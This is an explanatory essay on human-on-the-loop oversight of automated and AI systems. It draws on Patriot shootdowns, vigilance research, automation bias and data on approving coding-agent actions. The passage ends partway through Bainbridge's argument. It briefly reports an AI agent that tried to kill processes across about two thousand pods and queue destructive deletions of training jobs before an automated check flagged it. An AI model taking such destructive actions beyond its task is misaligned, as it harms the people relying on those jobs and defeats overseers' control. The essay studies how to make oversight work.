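# Human-on-the-loop oversight of AI systems: shutdown drills compared with passive monitoring

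## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system acts without waiting for permission while a person watches it and can stop it. Air-defence crews have worked this way for decades. Programmers now do so with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as code or a browser. The arrangement assumes that the person will notice when something goes wrong and stop the system, even after months without a problem. An organisation can prepare people for this by giving them good displays to watch, or by having them rehearse the stop itself, as a ship's crew rehearses abandoning ship. How much to rely on each is an old question in safety engineering that AI agents have made pressing.

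The first way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. When a person is in the loop, the system cannot act until someone approves. When a person is on the loop, the system proceeds unless someone deliberately stops it. When people are out of the loop, the system proceeds and nobody can intervene in time. Doing nothing has the same result in the last two arrangements, so distinguishing them also requires checking whether an attempt to stop the system would succeed before the harm occurred.

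Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on the action, so the answer can vary within a single system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about its coding agent, includes an example from the firm Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and submit finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning. If nobody is awake to watch, the engineers are out of the loop for every step the agents take at night. They are in the loop for the last action, merging the new code into Nuro's codebase, because that waits for their review.

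### Where the terms come from

The idea of human-on-the-loop oversight is older than the term. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, used the term "supervisory control" for work in which a person instructs and monitors a computer that directly controls the system. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts regardless of human input. The border between in the loop and on the loop lies between step five, where the computer acts if the person approves, and step six, where it acts unless the person stops it in time. Sheridan also worried about how supervisory control would affect people. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, quotes a later warning against "blissfully trusting the technology and abandoning responsibility for one's own actions".

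The three "loop" terms became widely known through the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

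The US Defense Department uses different terms. Under its current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly matches in the loop. The on-the-loop counterpart is the "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which is designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An override that works too late therefore does not meet the definition. The 2012 version called this category "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out that the new text also drops "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, although the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

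American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials and commentators often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy.

Labels can also mislead about how people use a particular machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) discusses the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator in the field makes the final decision on each target, which is in-the-loop control. A label that overstates human control can have worse results. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012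 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) classed some weapons as fully autonomous even though they technically had a human on the loop, because the supervision was too limited to matter.

### Cases near the borders

A coding agent that shows an approval prompt before each command keeps the user in the loop, because the command never runs if the user walks away. Yet Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. An experiment by the company is better evidence. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at stake, which may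 have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. Still, if users approve nineteen in twenty dangerous commands late in a session, they are in the loop in form only. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is probably easier to judge than a shell command that follows dozens of others, and people have more opinions about it.

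If a system announces an action and carries it out ten seconds later unless someone objects, the human is on the loop by definition but may not have time to judge the action. Ten seconds is plenty for a person who is already looking and can see the error at a glance, such as a wrong name on an outgoing email, but very little for someone who must first work out whether a radar track is a missile or a friendly aircraft. The length of the veto window therefore has to depend on how long the judgement takes.

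If one person supervises 300 agents and gives each a minute of attention in turn, a full round takes five hours, and an agent that goes wrong just after its turn will go unobserved for most of that time. Damage can happen much faster. Anthropic describes an incident in which one of its agents, deep in a long session, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs running on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A supervisor checking agents in turn would almost certainly have reached this one too late. In practice, such a supervisor needs software to select which agents to look at, and is therefore on the loop only for the problems the software flags.

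Some systems halt unless someone responds, like the devices in train cabs that brake when the driver stops responding. Each response approves the next stretch of work, so the person is in the loop at intervals and on the loop in between. A related Pentagon rule requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commanders intended. A system that needs regular responses fails safe when the person is absent, but it gives less protection against a person who is present and responds from habit, which is also a weakness of approval prompts.

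### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

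During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements, nine of them against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

The Tornado was shot down first, on 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic identification query, most likely because its transponder had lost power, and the battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes that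 might have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On that account a person fired, so the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise describes some of the 2003 incidents as semi-automatic engagements in which a human confirmed a misidentified track. Sources differ on how much time was available. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. These figures may well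 cover different periods: the window for cancelling an automatic engagement, the crew's decision, and the whole episode up to impact. For the Tornado, the ministry's figure of one minute has the best support, since the British inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

The F/A-18 case is the clearer example of a veto that existed but could hardly be used. Hawley relates that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, in effect improvising an in-the-loop gate, since nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either did not know or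 forgot under pressure that the batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch, arguing that the evidence to do so was available. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. To use the veto while the interceptor was in the air, the director first had to realise that an order to get ready had already become an order to fire, and then doubt a track that the system presented as an incoming missile.

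Conditions in Iraq made operators even less likely to doubt the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Yet the operating protocol was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and training taught operators to trust the software.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This put people firmly back in the loop, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to request authorisation and receive an answer. Hawley judged that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, though fortunately no more missiles came.

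### What a supervisor needs

Four conditions for real supervision follow from what the Patriot crews lacked.

The first requirement is enough time to get from noticing a problem to halting it before it causes harm. In the F/A-18 engagement, the operators had only a missile's flight time to do this.

The supervisor also needs to know what the system is doing and what it will do next if left alone. The Tornado crew knew too little about the sky around them, while the tactical director knew too little about the state of the director's own weapons.

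Authority means the right to stop the system and the backing to do so on a suspicion. Patriot crews formally had the right to hold fire, but their organisation prized "trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes. If a crew mistakenly held fire on a real anti-radiation missile, it might have killed them.

The last requirement is a working means of stopping the system. Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where an operator could correct one engagement and let the rest proceed. The standby order was an imprecise substitute because it disarmed the launchers against all targets.

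The Pentagon's directive sets similar conditions. Interfaces must give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. The article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act has similar aims. If any of the four conditions is missing, a person nominally on the loop is in fact out of it. Hawley would add the crew's skill as a separate condition. Hawley calls an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system" and says officials too readily accept "a warm body" at the controls as proof of human control.

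Patriot crews did practise, but investigators criticised their training for its "rote drills". The crews became good at the routines they rehearsed, and the Army took that for readiness. Anyone who recommends drills for overseers of AI has to explain how those drills would differ.

In-the-loop control is still not the right choice everywhere. Hawley accepts that people who must approve each shot would be overwhelmed by a salvo of ballistic missiles. The Pentagon applies the same reasoning when it exempts operator-supervised weapons from its most senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft. But the exemption relies on human supervisors when they have the least time to act.

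### How AI agents move people from approving to supervising

Software developers are quickly making the same move by choice. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in strategy, from approving each step to interrupting when users see a reason to.

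That reading is plausible, but so are others. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, includes Anthropic's own caveat that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may only reflect users getting round to changing the setting. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. And users may interrupt just to add a detail they forgot, not because they see danger. The 9% therefore measures how often people intervene, not how many of the agent's serious mistakes they catch.

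Tedium, like trust, leads people to supervise AI systems less closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and mentions a setting that skips every approval prompt. Anthropic found that by the summer of 2026, 62% of users had at some point used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts already off.

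On 14 August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans. In this mode, an automated classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Otherwise, the work continues unless the user intervenes. The classifier now approves actions in the user's place, which moves the user from in the loop to on the loop.

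In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. People may also be a weak second line of defence, since the testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about one in twenty. The testers were clicking through prompts rather than supervising a running agent, so the result does not transfer directly. But auto mode does rely on the user to catch what the classifier misses. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

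In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the programmer Addy Osmani describes a way of working in which a developer hands the agent a bounded task and stays nearby, "able to interrupt, but mostly not involved". Osmani places the centre of gravity of software engineering there.

### The steps of a stop

To be "able to interrupt" an automated system, a person must be able to complete five different steps, and failing at any one of them is enough to let the harm happen. The second shootdown shows what each step would have required of the tactical director.

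| Step | In the F/A-18 engagement |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | See that a launcher had fired on an order meant only as preparation |
| Judge what it is | Recognise the "ballistic missile" as a false track |
| Decide to stop | Accept the risk of calling off a shot at what might be a real missile |
| Carry out the stop | Have the interceptor aborted in flight |
| Confirm that everything has stopped | Check that no other launcher in automatic mode would fire at the same track |

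Safety engineers have tools for different parts of this sequence. A dashboard displays a system's current state, which a person has to look at and interpret. An alarm draws attention to a condition that someone defined in advance as abnormal. An emergency stop is triggered by one deliberate action and brings the system to a safe state, in which people can leave it without further harm. In a shutdown drill, the responsible people carry out some or all of the five steps as a planned rehearsal.

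Relying on the dashboard alone is passive monitoring, which means watching displays or logs for rare problems with nothing else to do until one appears. The watcher practices looking but gets very little practice in the other four steps, because on most days there is nothing to judge or stop.

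## Why attention fades when people only watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His experiments, published in 1948, founded research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare and unpredictable events over a long watch.

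### Mackworth's clock

Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white dial, one step every second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives a rate of 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements were skips. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

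Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered fully. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other tasks. According to the National Academies, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

The initial detection rate matters as much as its decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which people detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start, so they missed at least one in seven even when fresh. After 80 to 120 minutes, they detected between just over 50% and 75%.

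Mackworth also tried giving people a reason to pay attention. In one version, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but detection rose sharply once it came. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and the experimenters told participants to expect more signals then. This had no effect. The telephone message may therefore have helped by interrupting the watch, not by encouraging people. *The vigilance decrement* takes that view, noting that interruptions and feedback reduced the decline in detection in Mackworth's experiments, while urging people to be especially attentive did not. Reminding supervisors how dangerous a system is will probably not keep them alert for long.

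### Sensitivity and the willingness to report

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or may see just as well but want more evidence before speaking up. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that every event produces some evidence in the observer's mind. Signals produce more evidence than noise on average, but the two distributions overlap, so a faint signal can look like strong noise. The observer sets a cut-off and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Reporting a real signal is a hit, failing to report one is a miss, and reporting a signal that was not there is a false alarm.

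Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has z-values of about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

The cut-off is the response criterion, written β. It states how much likelier the evidence must be to come from a signal than from noise before the observer reports it. The best criterion depends on how common signals are and on what each kind of error costs. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives a formula that also counts the rewards for correct answers. If only errors matter, it reduces to:

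ln β = ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the proportion of events that are signals. The table applies this to an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.

| Signals among all events | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Ideal ln β | Signals caught | False alarms among other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 4.6 | 10% | 0.05% |
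| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

The ideal cut-off lies midway between the two averages when half of all events are signals, but when only 1% are, it moves so far up that nine signals in ten fall below it. This cut-off minimises the number of errors, even though missing so many signals looks like negligence. Over 10,000 events, the ideal observer makes about 95 errors, and someone who never reports a signal makes 100. When signals are this rare and misses and false alarms count equally, careful watching therefore prevents only about five errors.

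If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two terms cancel and the observer should again catch 84%, but with many more false alarms. The watcher's criterion depends on the consequences the watcher experiences. An organisation may believe that a missed failure would be catastrophic, but if it reprimands people for needless stops and failures almost never happen, it teaches its watchers to use the criterion in the middle row.

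### What changes during a watch

Psychologists disagreed from the start about whether people on watch become less sensitive to signals or less willing to report them. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people stay as sensitive but report more cautiously, although their own participants did not show the usual drop in detections. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity declined. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time while sensitivity (d′) stayed level, which supports Broadbent and Gregory.

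In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. In Parasuraman's experiments, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. When events came more slowly, or the standard was in view, people only became more reluctant to report. The National Academies similarly conclude that true perceptual decline occurs mainly in very demanding conditions. On this account, a display that shows the normal value beside the current one should protect sensitivity, because the watcher doesn't have to remember what is normal.

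*The vigilance decrement* questions even that conclusion, partly because people in many of these experiments gave so few false alarms. It also raises the simpler possibility, which researchers had noted in 1963, that people stop looking. Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 2 looks away for a quarter of the watch and reports nothing during that time. Hits fall from 84% to 63% and false alarms from 16% to 12%. The formula now gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a more cautious criterion, even though the watcher judges as well as before when looking.

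These three causes of missed faults need different remedies. Clearer displays help people who cannot tell a fault from normal operation, but they do little for people who see a possible fault and keep quiet, and nothing for people who are reading email instead of watching. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and any of the three causes could explain this. To find out which, researchers would need to know how often the testers also refused harmless commands and whether they read the prompts at all.

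### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even without a long decline in attention. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had participants look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The increase is much smaller than the ideal observer's jump from 16% to 90% in the table, so people respond to rarity less than an observer who only minimized the number of errors would.

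Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants take back their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that people had been pressing "no" too quickly and often knew it at once. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct themselves. Similarly, adding an undo option to an approval prompt or stop button helps people who clicked from habit, provided the action is reversible, but doesn't help those who never saw the danger.

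Gawron describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which watchers estimate how common signals are from how often they report one. A watcher who is cautious about reporting misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious. If that is right, a long quiet period on a dashboard makes people less ready to believe the next sign of trouble, whether the system was behaving well or they were overlooking its faults.

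### Supervisors with little to do

Watching a clock is simpler than supervising a machine that has its own goals and does most of its own work. Supervising several uncrewed vehicles at once is a closer comparison. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), participants at MIT each supervised four simulated vehicles on a four-hour mission to find, track and destroy targets. Software planned the routes. Only one target became available each hour, and the vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. Participants sat three to a room with magazines, snacks, their phones and an internet connection, and Hart filmed them. Thirty participants produced complete data.

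The operators spent 34% of their time concentrating on the mission, 22% watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and the remaining 44% not looking at it. Their concentration fell each hour until the third, then levelled off. The mission required them to be busy less than 2% of the time, but on average they kept themselves busy for 11%, by replanning routes and ordering searches that nobody had asked for. People dislike having nothing to do, and to avoid this they will interfere with a system that is working well. In this case the extra activity helped the operators find and destroy targets but disrupted the software's tracking.

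More than a third of participants still destroyed every hostile target, while five destroyed none. The winner concentrated for 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant but looked back at the mission roughly every 86 seconds. The other participant, who used a personal laptop during pauses in the argument instead, did not finish in the top eight.

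Hart concludes that distraction doesn't necessarily harm a mission and can even keep people alert. That holds for this mission because little could go wrong in 86 seconds. A target stayed available to find, whereas a jump of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second. Checking every minute or two would be a good way to supervise a slow-moving agent, but it would be useless against one that can queue the deletion of a training cluster's jobs between checks.

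Attention can also fade later than the classic half-hour. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones, confirming or correcting the software's recommendations on a stream of images. The harder task was to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. With software that was right only 60% of the time, accuracy held up fairly well for 45 minutes, fell over the following hour and then recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. An operator on an ordinary shift gets no such boost halfway through, when a fault is just as likely. Automation complacency, in which people come to depend on automation that is usually right, is a separate problem.

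### Tired, bored or both

The leading explanation of the vigilance decrement is that attention is a limited resource that continuous use drains. If so, watching is hard work, harder tasks should cause steeper declines and rest should restore performance. Gawron quotes three leading proponents of this view as saying that "under load is a myth". Much of the evidence fits. People who have just finished a watch rate its mental workload above that of mental arithmetic, and their stress hormones rise during it. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes.

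But Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that the theory does not explain how soon performance starts to fall or how quickly a short break restores it. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Half a minute seems too short to replenish a resource that five minutes of work had used up.

The main rival explanation is boredom. On this "mindlessness" account, repetition makes responses automatic and the mind wanders, so a less monotonous task should hold people's attention better. In several experiments, participants watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. But in another experiment, monitoring three displays at once made the decline steeper and almost immediate. Automatic responding also isn't always harmful. When Fisk and Schneider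 trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect the targets without effort, the decline disappeared.

In a newer proposal that combines the two, people keep their capacity for attention but gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it drifts to their own thoughts. This fits the drone simulation well, because the students rated the workload as low, lost their sense of engagement and did better again when they knew the end was near. Sharpe and Tyndall object that the proposal does not explain why lapses seem inevitable.

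For job design, the theories differ most on whether to give the supervisor more to do. Extra tasks should help if attention fades from boredom, but if it fades because watching drains a mental resource, they will drain that resource faster. The National Academies cite findings that a little added mental demand helped, but that beyond a fairly low level, performance got worse and attention again declined over time. That level probably differs from job to job, so an employer would have to find it by testing.

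### From the laboratory to the control room

Critics have long argued that these experiments exaggerate the problem because participants stare at dull stimuli that mean nothing to them, while people at work talk to colleagues, take breaks and know their systems well enough to guess when trouble is likely. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that such factors change the size of the decline, but argue that the underlying limit is real and matters most when the work is passive, lasts a long time, or involves searching for rare events.

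A recent scoping review of vigilance at work found that performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air-traffic and lifeguarding tasks. This consistency across occupations is more persuasive than the size of the effects, which were often very large by a measure called partial eta squared, with values above 0.70. Sharpe and colleagues go too far in inferring from these values that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. Partial eta squared excludes variation due to other factors before calculating the share, so a modest decline that nearly everyone shows can produce a high value.

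Lifeguards are a useful test because they are motivated to pay attention. In studies by Sharpe and others, their detection of drowning swimmers began to decline as early as five minutes into continuous watching, and experience reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to detect enemy silhouettes, and the researchers advised limiting the duty to an hour. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people monitor a simulated air-traffic radar for two hours, with ten signals every half-hour, and their responses also slowed. These were all simulations or closely observed tasks, so the critics' point about ordinary working days still stands. However, people are probably more alert when researchers are timing them than on a quiet night at work, so these studies would overstate how well they normally perform.

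The critics' argument also mainly concerns the decline over time. Real work makes matters worse in another way, because signals are much rarer than in the laboratory. Mackworth's participants saw at least 24 an hour, while an operator may go for months without a serious failure. The low-prevalence effect suggests that the operator will do badly from the first minute of a shift.

AI is extending this kind of work to more people. Sharpe and colleagues cite radiology tools, hospital triage software and systems that detect anomalies in industrial plants, where people who used to search for problems now oversee a machine's search. They call the passive monitor's role "perhaps the worst possible fit for human attentional architecture". They add that each member of a team may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a failure, but acknowledge that very little research has tested this.

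### Keeping a watcher alert

Shorter watches have the best evidence behind them. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after a half-hour break, and even half-minute pauses helped in the 1958 experiment. But if half of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes, a half-hour watch still includes most of it. Sharpe and colleagues note that safety-critical industries have no agreed limit based on this research for how long a person should monitor without a break. Rotation also has a drawback that vigilance experiments do not measure, since the person taking over has to work out what the system has been doing.

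Adding a second watcher does not reliably improve monitoring. The National Academies found that teams beat single monitors in some experiments, did no better in others and did worse in at least one. In one study, a partner improved performance only when that partner could see how well the other person was doing. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil reduce the decline in attention over time but do not eliminate it.

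Feedback on hits and misses also helps, and in Mackworth's experiments it reduced or even eliminated the decline. But outside the laboratory, nobody can tell the watcher about a missed failure until it comes to light, which may happen much later or never.

Airport security addresses this problem with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. When the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. This makes targets more frequent, supplies the missing feedback, and gives the employer a record of how many of these threats each screener catches.

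In theory, if inserted targets raise the proportion of signals from 1% to 10%, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally catches 46% of targets instead of 10%. False alarms rise from 0.05% of harmless bags to about 1.8%. This works only if screeners care about missing the inserted targets. Nine in ten targets would be fake, and a screener who thought missing a fake did not matter would have no reason to change the criterion.

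Experiments partly support the idea. Wolfe's group reported in 2007 that several attempts to make people less cautious about reporting rare targets had failed, but that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback worked. People stayed less cautious when they went back to rare targets without feedback. The National Academies also cite several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later outperformed those trained with rare ones. But Gawron reports that newly trained operators show an especially steep decline because training leads them to expect too many signals, and that making signals rarer in training reduces the decline. Both findings can be true if frequent targets improve people's initial performance, which then declines. In that case, the benefit of a single course of training will wear off, and the bursts have to continue on the job.

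Gawron also compares false signals to crying wolf, and cites a radar experiment in which irrelevant signals greatly slowed responses to real ones. Airport screeners avoid much of this problem because the software identifies artificial threats within moments. In a control room, an operator who spent even a minute on a fake fault might miss a real one.

An inserted target must look real and do no harm if the watcher misses it. A picture of a knife in a suitcase easily meets both conditions. For people who oversee AI agents, the nearest equivalent so far is the dangerous command that Anthropic inserted into its testers' approval prompts. Anthropic used the command to measure attention, but the same method could help maintain attention if people learned immediately what they had approved.

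## How reliance on automation wears down understanding and skill

An alert supervisor watching the right screen can still fail in three ways. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice over evidence that it is wrong. The out-of-the-loop problem means not knowing what state the system is in when one has to take over. Despite its name, this problem affects people who are formally on the loop, meaning they are still able to intervene.

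Suppose a ship's navigation system loses its satellite signal and the ship drifts off course. A complacent officer does not check the position by other means. An officer with automation bias sees that a buoy is not where the electronic chart shows it, but believes the chart anyway. An officer who is out of the loop realises that the ship is off course but cannot say where it is or which way to turn.

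### Complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they watched for any it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose routine alternated.

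Some of the people with constant automation had automation that was consistently poor, so predictability, as well as quality, seems to breed complacency. The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that people with several tasks had been dividing their attention sensibly, giving the least to the one that seemed to need it least. This is a problem for employers, because supervisors neglect the machine when they have other work but are prone to the vigilance decrement when they don't.

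Failures in that experiment were more frequent than in real work. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had people watch for a single automation failure in a half-hour session. People with several tasks were more likely to miss it than people watching one simple display, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If a coding agent makes one serious error in every 500 changes and a proper review takes ten minutes, a reviewer who catches every error spends about 83 hours for each one found. A reviewer who catches half of them spends about 167. That much review is worthwhile for a payment system but not for a throwaway script. Complacency is checking less than the stakes justify, and a supervisor can become complacent without noticing by checking no more carefully when the agent moves from the script to the payment system.

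### Automation bias

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events it did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

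Errors of omission overlap with complacency, since a person who has stopped checking will miss whatever the machine misses. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine despite available evidence to the contrary. Telling such a person to look more often will probably not help much. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is only a partial example of this, because it accepted the computer's wrong classification but had little other information to set against it.

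### Taking over without knowing the state

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people perform when automation fails and they have to carry on alone. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions, and varied how much control participants kept. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on and what it implied, was associated with slower decisions.

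Participants under full automation could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute this loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a machine decide can read the relevant facts without working out how they fit together, as they would have to if they were making the decision themselves. Participants who kept more control of the decisions lost less awareness. If that explanation is right, a supervisor can read all the information on a dashboard and still not be ready to take over.

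### Bainbridge's argument

These experiments lasted minutes or hours. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge considered what happens over a career. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants. Her argument has six premises.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are the easy parts of the job, and leave the rest to the operator. The operator still has the hard work of monitoring the machine and taking over when it cannot cope.

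Second, operators usually take over because something has gone wrong. They then have to take unusual actions, so they should be more skilled and less busy than average.

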